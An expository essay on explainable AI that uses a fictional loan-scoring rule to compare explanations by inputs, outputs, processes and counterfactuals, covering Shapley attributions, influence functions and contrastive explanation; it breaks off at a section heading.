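# Which aspects of an AI model should be explained: inputs, outputs, processes or counterfactuals

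## What an explanation explains, and what it explains with

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Most of these models learn from data. A training algorithm goes through many past examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. The resulting model can be accurate even though nobody, including the developer, can readily say why it produced a particular output. Research on this problem grew quickly after 2016. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on it that year, and that the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which set off a long argument over a "right to explanation" for automated decisions.

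*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as any presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Under this broad definition, someone explaining an AI system can describe the data that went in (the inputs), the result that came out (the output), the computation in between (the process), or what would have changed the result (a counterfactual). These mostly serve different purposes, as a small example shows.

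### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this rule, where money is in thousands of pounds:

Score = 2 × income − debt − 3 × years of age over 55

The bank approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant is 65, earns 40 and owes 20. Her score is 80 − 20 − 30 = 30, so the bank refuses her. Another applicant is under 55, earns 45 and owes 15. He scores 75, and the bank approves him.

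The bank, its rule and both applicants are fictional. Real credit models use more features (input variables, such as income or age) and can rarely be written as one line of arithmetic. This rule is small enough that a reader can check any explanation of it against the whole model.

The applicant asks, "Why was I refused?" The bank could truthfully reply in any of these ways:

- Inputs: "You earn £40,000, you owe £20,000 and you are 65."
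- Output: "Your score was 30, and we lend at 50 or more."
- Process: "The model doubles your income, subtracts your debt, and then subtracts three points for each year of your age over 55."
- Counterfactual: "Had you earned £10,000 more, we would have approved the loan."

She learns something different from each. She can't tell from the list of inputs which ones hurt her. The score shows how far short she fell, but not why. If she has her own figures, she can use the description of the process to work out her score and how much her age lowered it, but not what score she needed. The counterfactual gives her something to aim for, but doesn't show that her age played any part.

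### Target, explaining factors and link

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, take from the philosophy of science a simple anatomy of explanation. Every explanation has a target, the thing it accounts for, which philosophers call the explanandum. It has explaining factors, the facts someone cites to account for the target, which philosophers call the explanans. And it has a link that connects the two. (Usage varies. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of how to evaluate XAI, reserves "explanation" for the procedure and "explanans" for what the procedure delivers, such as a heatmap laid over an image.)

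The link can be a mere association or causal. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes the two using the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which, roughly, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probabilities of its values. Suppose most applicants from one postcode fail to get loans from the bank. Postcode and refusal are then associated, but changing the postcode on a form would not change the score, as changing the income would, because the rule doesn't include postcode. Freiesleben and König think that people who ask for explanations usually want a causal link, which they say is harder to establish.

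The four options play different roles in this structure. The output, here the score of 30, is usually the target, and the inputs are usually the explaining factors. The process can be either, and Freiesleben and König put "intermediate model elements" on both of their lists. An engineer may use the age penalty to explain the score, or may try to explain the penalty itself, probably by pointing to the training data or a design decision. Counterfactuals appear on neither list. They state the link between a factor and a target. For example, "Had you earned £10,000 more, we would have approved the loan" connects income to the refusal by stating that a change in income would have changed the decision.

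These are only the usual roles, and a different question can make any of the four the target. Inputs become the target when the applicant asks why her file shows a debt of £20,000, or what data the bank holds on her. *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study of what users want to know about AI systems, found demand for explanations of both the input data and the output itself. For outputs, people mostly wanted to know how best to use them, what the system could and could not do, and how the output affected other parts of the system. One practitioner in the study called these "static explanations", more likely to come up early in someone's use of a system than in daily transactions.

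A question can also be about a counterfactual, as in "What would my score be if I paid off the debt?" The answer will cite the rule and her other figures. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) treats "what if", "why not" and "how to be that" as separate user questions and assigns different methods to them.

The output can also become part of an explanation, rather than the thing explained, when an institution acts on it. For example, a model gives a loan applicant a score of 30, and the bank refuses the loan. To explain the score, the bank has to cite income, debt and age. An explanation of the refusal would cite the score itself, along with the bank's choice to lend only at 50 or more, which is not part of the model.

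### Three confusions

Even when the parties agree on a target, a common mistake is to take an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. The rule subtracts three points for each year over 55, which fully explains why the applicant's age lowered her score, but it is not evidence that people of 65 repay their loans less often. Afroogh and colleagues write that, by default, XAI "explains" the model rather than the world.

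Their own loan example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose several features predict default, but each also varies with age for reasons unrelated to default. A model can learn to use age to subtract that variation, which makes the other features more predictive. A method that ranks features by importance will then correctly rank age highly, because the model relies on it, even though age may have no statistical relationship with default. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

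Freiesleben (2023), in *What does explainable AI explain?*, sorts XAI explanations by whether they concern the model or the modelled phenomenon, and by whether they are associative or causal. Afroogh and colleagues draw up a similar grid, but three of its four cells describe errors, and the fourth is a correct account of causes inside the model. This seems too strict. Researchers sometimes study a model because it may have picked up a pattern that humans missed, and Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept structures in the input data as a legitimate target of explanation. However, the two kinds of explanation need different evidence. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), engineers can check an explanation of a model's behaviour by comparing its predictions with the model's, whereas an explanation of the world requires independent evidence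 that connects it to the phenomenon, which for the loan rule would be repayment records.

The same distinction helps with a medical case that Afroogh and colleagues cite. A language model (a model trained on text) assigned imaging protocols in neuroradiology, and a heatmap method highlighted the words that mattered to its choices. Removing those words badly degraded the model's performance, but experts found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive concepts. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. The removal test suggests instead that the heatmaps were a fair guide to what the model relied on, so the experts' finding is a reason to worry more about the model than about the heatmaps.

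People also mistake an account of one result for an account of general behaviour. XAI researchers call an account of one result a local explanation and an account of general behaviour a global explanation. In Nauta and colleagues' notation, a local explanation concerns f(x), the model's output for a single input x, and a global explanation concerns the model f itself. Of the 312 papers in their survey that introduced an XAI method between 2014 and 2020, most offered methods for explaining single predictions. In the loan case, "your age counted against you" is true for the 65-year-old but false for every applicant under 55, whose age has no effect on the score.

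Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that these two targets differ fundamentally. Most philosophical theories of explanation deal with single facts or events, such as the length of a particular flagpole's shadow. A trained model covers infinitely many possible pairs of input and output, which makes it more like a law of nature than an event, and philosophers have no agreed account of how to explain a law. Engineers often approach the whole model through a surrogate, a simpler model M built so that M(x) ≈ f(x). But a surrogate is always somewhat false, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, a point Páez takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Páez would rather replace "explainable" with "understandable AI", where a simplification only has to be true enough to let someone use the system successfully. This proposal is reasonable for whole models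 but less convincing for the score of 30, which is a single fact with a short and complete derivation.

The remaining confusion is between actual reasons and good reasons. For Freiesleben and König, an explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision and a justification gives good reasons for it. The two often differ, and people are no better than machines in this respect. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of someone who explains their choice of seat by the comfort or the lighting when the real cause was which hand they favour. If the bank told the refused applicant only that she had too much debt for her income, she might think that a good reason to turn someone down. It would still be a poor explanation, because it leaves out the thirty points she lost for her age. Including them makes the decision look hard to defend, which is much of the value of an accurate explanation.

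Language models that write out reasons for their answers raise the same issue. In a study of news verification cited by Afroogh and colleagues, a quarter of the explanations generated by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave an incorrect rationale for a correct reliability label. A reader who checks the facts can learn that the stated reason was wrong, but not whether it was the model's actual reason.

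"Justification" has a second, wider meaning in this literature. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses it for the question of whether an organisation may defensibly use a model at all, considering everyone it will affect. The question is partly epistemic (is the model reliable?) and partly moral (is it fair, and does the institution have the authority?). Developers and the organisations that deploy the model are responsible for answering it. The paper contrasts this with contesting a decision, which concerns one past result and requires the decision subject (the person the decision is about) to find the error herself. The applicant could therefore receive a flawless explanation of her score and still not know whether any bank should score people this way.

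### How often people misread an explanation's scope

These distinctions would matter less if people noticed when an explanation did not cover their question. Mostly they do not. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, trained a small neural network on credit data and presented it to lay participants as a system for approving higher credit-card limits. They began by interviewing nine people about an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31, and showed them three kinds of explanation one at a time:

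- a feature-importance chart, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score;
- a counterfactual, which lists the smallest set of changes that would have produced a better score;
- a set of curves (known as ICE curves) that plot how Alex's score would move as one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed.

The participants generally understood what each display showed, but they also read in things it did not show. Seven of the nine inferred that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important ones for the original score, which does not follow. In the loan example, a modest rise in income would have secured approval, but income was not necessarily the main reason for the rejection. All nine assumed that the curves drawn for Alex would hold for other applicants, confusing one result with general behaviour. Showing all three displays side by side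 did not reliably help, since people tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed.

An online study with 316 participants measured this problem for two of the displays. Some questions could not be answered from the display, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had only the display and a short note about it recognised 28.7% of those questions for feature importance and 16.4% for the curves. A chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the display, and then supplied a display that answered it, raised the figures to 65.7% and 60.6%. The online study used a single credit scenario and mostly non-technical participants. It also left out counterfactuals, so the evidence about those rests on the nine interviews. Even so, the low recognition rates without the chatbot suggest that a bank cannot give customers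 a correct explanation of one thing and expect them not to mistake it for an explanation of another.

### One best method, or several kinds of explanation

If different questions need different explanations, it would help to know how many kinds there are. Yao proposes four, arranged along two axes. One axis runs from the particular case to the general pattern, and the other from the mechanism of the model to its social setting. Applied to the loan, the scheme looks like this:

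| | Particular | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanistic** | Diagnostic: what inside the model produced this score of 30 | Expectation: how the model behaves across applicants, for example that age never matters below 55 |
| **Social** | Explication: an account that this applicant can understand | Role: why a bank may use such a score to refuse loans, and who oversees it |

Yao sorts explanations by what someone could change after receiving one. A diagnostic explanation points to something in a particular trained model, while an expectation explanation points to the model's general design. An explication succeeds if the listener understands more, which depends on presentation as well as content. A role explanation points to the people, procedures and rules around the model.

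The types of explanation depend on one another. An explication that does not match the diagnostic facts may be clear but false, and a role explanation may need both an account that users can follow and some assurance about general behaviour. But Yao denies that any type is primary, and gives the example of a wrong prescription. Establishing that the prescriber is a doctor is enough to show that she was allowed to prescribe drugs, but it does not explain how the patient came to get the wrong one. For that, someone has to look for an error of judgement or a faulty test. Yao also compares most current XAI methods to an aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane just before a crash. Investigators need that record, but their report also has to cover pilots, maintenance crews and regulations, and recommend how to prevent the next accident.

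This scheme is in some tension with the distinction between reasons. Yao introduces role explanations as a way to justify using a model, so one of the four types of "explanation" is what Huang and Grote call justification. The label matters little as long as nobody gives a role explanation ("regulators have approved this model") to an applicant who wanted a diagnostic one.

The rival to pluralism is the hope for a single best method, which Freiesleben and König describe as a persistent belief among XAI researchers. On this view, the right technique, perhaps the popular feature-importance method SHAP, will always give the best explanation if its settings are chosen well. The motive is sensible, because a standard method would let outsiders compare explanations across models and keep companies from choosing the most flattering one.

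Freiesleben and König reply that purposes conflict, as the applicant's age shows. A counterfactual about her age is useless if she wants advice on getting a loan next year, because she cannot become younger, but it is what she needs if she wants to challenge the refusal as discriminatory. No single setting of a method can serve both purposes, because the first requires leaving age out and the second requires including it.

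Pluralism does not remove the worry about flattering explanations, and it may make it worse by giving the bank more explanations to choose from. As safeguards, Schuster and Boge, who call their position strongly pluralist, want each method to give consistent results for relevantly similar cases and different methods to agree in comparable contexts. They put the consistency of each method first, because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

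## Explaining a result by its inputs

When the bank explains its refusal by listing the applicant's income, debt and age, it is citing the values recorded in her file. A data scientist explaining the same refusal by its inputs would more likely report how much each feature contributed to the score. Someone who wanted to know why the model penalises age at all would look at the training examples, which here would be past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. People call all three "inputs", but the bank has to establish each one differently. It can check a recorded value against a payslip or a credit agreement, and it can measure a feature's contribution by running the model. It can usually only estimate the effect of a training example, because measuring it would mean retraining the model without that example.

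### Dividing a score among the features

Feature attribution methods calculate such contributions. Many of them, including SHAP, use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was originally a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the Shapley value of feature i as:

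φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

- M is the number of features, and M! is the number of orders in which someone could add them (six orders for three features).
- R is one of those orders, and the sum runs over all of them.
- S_R is the set of features that come before i in that order.
- v(S), the value function, is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the model's output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

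The value function needs a rule for filling in the features that are not yet known. The simplest rule is to copy them from a reference case, here the approved applicant, who scored 75. Replacing his income with hers lowers the score to 65. Replacing his debt with hers lowers it to 60, and replacing his age with hers lowers it to 30.

| Feature | Refused applicant | Reference applicant | Attribution |
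|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | −10 |
| Debt | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Age | 65 | under 55 | −30 |
| **Score** | **30** | **75** | **−45** |

The attributions add up to the gap between the two scores. The order of the features makes no difference, because the rule treats each feature separately. For linear models, Chen and colleagues give a shortcut that works the same way, multiplying each feature's coefficient by the feature's distance from its average value.

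Averaging over the orders matters when features interact. Suppose the bank applied the age penalty only to people who owed more than £15,000. Replacing age first would then leave the score unchanged, and replacing debt next would lower it by 35 points. In the opposite order, debt would subtract 5 points and age 30. The Shapley values would be −20 for debt and −15 for age, which splits the 30-point penalty equally between them.

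### When the smallest number matters most

Suppose the bank's file is wrong and the applicant owes nothing. Her correct score is 80 − 0 − 30 = 50, so the bank should have approved her. Debt had the smallest attribution of the three features, so a clerk who checked only the top-ranked one, age, would confirm that she is 65 and leave the refusal in place.

The attributions are correct. The −5 comes from comparing her recorded debt of 20 with the reference applicant's 15, but correcting the record moves her debt from 20 to 0, which adds 20 points. If the reference applicant had no debt, the attribution for debt would have been −20. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several commonly used references, including a row of zeros, the population average and random draws from the training data. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes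 assumptions of this sort, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state them.

Even a well-chosen reference can't reveal that a record is wrong. Someone who knows what the applicant owes has to see the recorded value, and data protection law often gives the applicant the right to see it.

A New York parole case described in Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) shows how much one wrong entry can matter. Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for his part, at sixteen, in a fatal armed robbery, and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, and one of its stated concerns was his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program. The evaluator had wrongly answered "yes" to question 19, on whether the prisoner appeared to have notable disciplinary issues.

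Rodríguez could see the wrong answer but not how much it had affected his score, because the company that sells COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret. So he compared results with other prisoners. One man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff reassessed him and changed only question 19 from "yes" to "no". A rehabilitation coordinator then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody corrected his score before he returned to the parole board in January 2017. The board granted him parole despite the score.

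The fall from 8 to 1 is strong but indirect evidence, because it comes from another man's file. Rodríguez also eventually got parole despite a high score, so the score did not settle the outcome by itself. Still, The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) makes a plausible case that he might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine how the program worked. He needed to know both what his file contained and what difference the error made.

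### True to the model or true to the data

The loan calculation used a single reference applicant. In practice, analysts often fill in the unknown features from a whole population, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Chen and colleagues describe two options, where f is the model and E stands for an average:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]. The analyst fixes the known features and draws the others from the population, ignoring any relationship between them.
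- Observational, also called conditional: v(S) = E[f(x) | S]. The analyst draws the unknown features only from combinations that realistically occur with the known ones.

Suppose we know only that an applicant is 65. The interventional method fills in incomes from applicants of all ages, while the observational method fills in incomes typical of 65-year-olds. Those incomes may be lower because many 65-year-olds have retired, in which case the observational method attributes some of the effect of low income to age. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions are equal only when the features are independent of one another.

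The main objection to the observational method is that it can credit features the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict whether people would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional method gave BMI an attribution of zero, while the observational method gave it some of the credit because BMI varies with features the model does use. In the same way, the observational method could attribute the bank's refusal to the applicant's postcode, although the bank's rule doesn't include postcode. Chen and colleagues note that this could help expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers removed, but that a simple analysis of correlations could do so too.

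The interventional method has the opposite problem. It can require the model to score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Freiesleben and König point out that models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, often give different outputs for such cases. They accept that testing a model on these cases can help with debugging or robustness checks, but they think that for most other purposes people want to know how a model behaves on the kind of data it was trained to handle.

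Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lender LendingClub, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. They then set the features to their average values one by one, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which they call "true to the model". They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using the genes' activity in leukaemia patients. Here the observational ranking, which they call "true to the data", found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across genes that vary together.

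Both results are somewhat weaker than they look. The loan test changed one feature at a time and held the others fixed, which is the kind of change the interventional method assumes. In the gene test, interventional values did about as well once the researchers switched to a type of linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for the observational values took six hours. Observational values, also called conditional values, are hard to compute in general. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they depend on averages that are hard to estimate, and describes the choice between the two methods as an ongoing debate.

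The interventional method seems the better choice for the refused applicant. She wants to know what the bank's model did with her file, and the model will score any file it receives, even one that a clerical error has made unrealistic.

### What attributions cannot tell a user

Suppose the applicant knows her attributions and wants to use them to predict what would happen if her income changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many methods and models, she may do no better than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

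- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline (the reference case or population).
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what its own function would receive alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Its second condition is that the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple bent lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

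A variation on the loan rule shows why the theorem holds. Under the real rule, income contributes 80 points at 40 and 90 at 45, so the applicant's income attribution is −10. A different model could have income contribute 80 points at 40, 76 at 42 and 90 at 45. The attribution would still be 80 − 90 = −10, but a small pay rise would lower her score. The attribution depends on the difference between the two end points, so she can't tell from it which way the score moves near her own income. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any attribution and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

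They express the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, that the score rises with income near this applicant and that it falls. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. For any test based only on the attributions:

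Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, and always rejecting the first hypothesis scores 0 and 1 respectively. No test based on the attributions can beat this trade-off. The same limit applies to testing whether a model is sensitive to a feature at all, so an attribution of zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from any attribution method that satisfies its two requirements, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey misread it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

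Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem arises often in practice, not only in the worst case covered by the theorem. First, they showed that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time, on average, across a family of very simple one-feature models. Second, they trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

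These results are compatible with the LendingClub test, in which Shapley values did help to lower predicted risk. Chen and colleagues used logistic regression, where the log odds of default are a linear function of the features, and they moved each feature to its average rather than by a small step. Attributions are informative in that setting. If the applicant knew that the bank's score was linear in income, she could divide her attribution of −10 by the income difference of −5 and correctly conclude that each extra £1,000 adds two points.

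The theorem also does not rule out other approaches. For small enough changes to an input, the model's gradient (its slope at that input) gives reliable answers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing outputs to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, but it also gives a positive result for attributing outputs to groups of features.

The most direct option is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten pixels could take about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. But someone who already has a specific change in mind needs only one run. The bank can enter a debt of zero and see that the score is 50, much as reassessing the other prisoner showed how much question 19 counted.

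### Tracing an output to training examples

These explanations all take the trained model as given. But if the bank learned its rule from past loans, a few dozen defaults by older borrowers may account for most of the age penalty. The natural way to test whether one past loan mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Researchers call that change the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every example would require one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a large language model.

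Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, the influence of a training example z on an output z′ is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

- θ* stands for the trained model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusted.
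- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an example.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss would change if someone adjusted each parameter slightly. The ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side so that the terms multiply to give a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around θ*, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

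Roughly, the score is high when the parameter changes that would help the model predict z would also help it predict z′. A high positive score means removing z should make the model worse at predicting z′.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but neural network training rarely does. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula computable but move its result away from the leave-one-out effect. That effect is itself an imperfect measure of influence, because it varies with the randomness of training and misses groups of examples that teach the same thing. If fifty documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them together.

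Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training examples. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained on the full data had learned the pattern or fact, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The best result was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where BM25, a standard keyword-search method, scored 100%. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35% but still beat keyword search.

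Many of the apparent misses were related to the output. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant things, such as Paris without France. This may be part of how models learn facts, since single mentions are far more common and can teach a model which answers are likely. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the most influential passages are not always the ones that state the fact, although the two overlap more as models grow. A user who wants a source that supports an answer is therefore asking for something different from a user who wants to know what caused it.

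Other recent results are mixed. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity and shared words mostly gave different results about which documents mattered. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. The paper's own benchmark uses invented facts, so a model can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it.

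The most telling check of influence estimates is to retrain the model on different data and compare the results. *STRIDE* (2026) did this for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the training data for each model size. The predictions of two earlier methods, one of them gradient-based, correlated only weakly with the true effects, at about 0.07 to 0.15. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. But *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that removing the most influential sentences damaged a model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. That check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were small.

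Engineers have made more progress on scale than on accuracy. *LoRIF* (2026) applied influence functions to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but it reports that reducing the computation makes the attributions worse. For now, the scores are most useful for finding documents worth a closer look, because an engineer can then test a suspicion by changing the data and retraining. They are a much weaker basis for paying authors for their contribution to an output or for blaming a particular document, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

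## Choosing which output to explain

The attributions in the loan example explain the score of 30. But the applicant asked about the refusal, and the bank's next step, such as sending a rejection letter or offering a smaller loan, is what affects her life. People call the score, the refusal and the bank's next step the system's output, and a correct explanation of one can leave the others unexplained.

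### Scores, decisions and actions

If the bank lowered its threshold from 50 to 25, the applicant's score and its attributions would stay the same, but the bank would now approve her. The attributions can't fully explain either decision because they leave out the threshold.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make this argument about business systems in general. A credit model predicts whether someone will default, whereas a lender decides whether to lend, and it may accept a risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. Their simplest example has three features, each either 0 or 1:

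Score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The system outputs yes for any score of 1 or more. When all three features are 1, the score is 22, and the Shapley values (measured from a case where all three are 0) are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃. A₃ looks like the most important feature, but it can never change the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is 1, the score reaches the threshold without A₃, and if both are 0, the score is 0 whatever A₃ is.

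One remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This correctly gives A₃ a value of zero, but it doesn't show what would change a decision, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate with 71,938 LendingClub loans. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and the applicant's income, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. Changing either one to the average would have led to approval. They then lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant would now have had to change both, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

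Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to list the smallest sets of features that would reverse the decision, and these lists do distinguish the two lenders. The lender is artificial because LendingClub had issued all of these loans, but the problem with the weights is arithmetic and would arise at a real bank too.

Some decisions depend on more than one score. In another of their case studies, a charity for veterans chooses which households to write to by multiplying the predicted chance that a household will donate by the predicted amount it would give. For one selected household, the average size of its past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model that predicted the amount. Yet this feature appeared in all six sets of features that, if changed, would have reversed the decision to write.

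The action can differ from the decision as well. A bank's system may flag a card payment because the estimated risk of fraud is high, or because the possible loss is large. The bank might then block the card or send the cardholder a message. In the parole case, the board released Glenn Rodríguez despite his high COMPAS score, so explaining the score would not explain his release.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, proposes that we can at least partly explain an event by citing anything without which it would not have happened. By this test, the bank's threshold helps explain the refusal but not the score. If a loan officer could have overruled the refusal and chose not to, that choice helps explain the letter but not the model's decision.

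### Refused rather than what?

Even an explanation of a single decision can answer different questions. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he chose the apple rather than another fruit. "Because he was hungry" answers the first question but not the second. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the contrast, or foil.

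Suppose the refused applicant compares herself with the approved one. Income, debt and age each account for part of the gap between her score of 30 and his score of 75, so explaining the gap requires all three. But her age alone explains why she was refused when he was approved. With his income and debt but her own age, she would score 90 − 15 − 30 = 45, and the bank would still refuse her. With his age and her own finances, she would score 60 and get the loan.

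In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should look for a cause that is present in the first case and has no counterpart in the second. A drought can explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year. If another country also had a drought but no famine, the drought can't explain why only India had one, but the Indian government's failure to store enough food may. Lipton leaves open what to do when the two cases differ in several ways, as the loan applicants do, but with a model we can test each difference in turn.

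Lipton also points out that a comparison holds fixed whatever the two cases share. The bank could therefore keep age out of its answer by comparing the refused applicant with another 65-year-old, who owes the same amount but earns 60. That person scores 120 − 20 − 30 = 70. Only their incomes differ, so the bank can truthfully say that the refused applicant was turned down because she earned less. Anyone checking for age discrimination should insist on a comparison with someone younger.

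In the LendingClub study, the explanation for one refusal depended on what the applicant was compared with. The applicant wanted to borrow $28,000, which was $16,122 more than the average, and asking for the average amount would have reversed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then compared each of the applicant's features with the value they would expect for an approved applicant whose other features were the same. By that standard, the loan was only $123 larger than expected, and low income was the only explanation left. They take this to mean that similar applicants borrow similar amounts. But the "other features" included the monthly instalment, and all the loans had the same length and interest rate, so the instalment almost fixes the loan amount, which would have looked normal for nearly any applicant.

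A well-chosen contrast is still useful, especially for repairs. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the car needs to run, and removing one of them might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault. Similarly, the applicant's income is one of the causes of her score of 30, but without it she would have scored even lower.

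### Whether every question has a contrast

Some philosophers, including van Fraassen, hold that every request for an explanation has a contrast, even if nobody states it. The main objection, which Gijsbers traces to Paul Humphreys, is that someone can ask why a piece of copper burned green without wondering about any other colour. Defenders can reply that the question means "green rather than some other colour". Gijsbers therefore imagines someone who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every contrast offered except "rather than there not being a green flame here". That contrast rules nothing out, and the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben calls this sort of addition "a tedious pleonasm".

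Gijsbers accepts that such a question makes sense, but thinks a complete explanation would have to list everything that made a difference to the flame, which nobody could do. On his view, an answer to a contrastive question is a fragment of that complete explanation. This would also explain why contrastive questions can be easier to answer. In Lipton's example, a taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all.

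Assuming that every question has a contrast is a good working rule for AI, though it isn't always true. The bank can answer "Why 30?" completely by writing out 80 − 20 − 30, but only because the person asking takes the rule and the file for granted. Few models are simple enough to explain this way. With SHAP, someone who asks "Why 30?" always gets an answer to "Why 30 rather than the baseline score?", and may not know what the baseline was.

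### One token, a whole answer or a tendency

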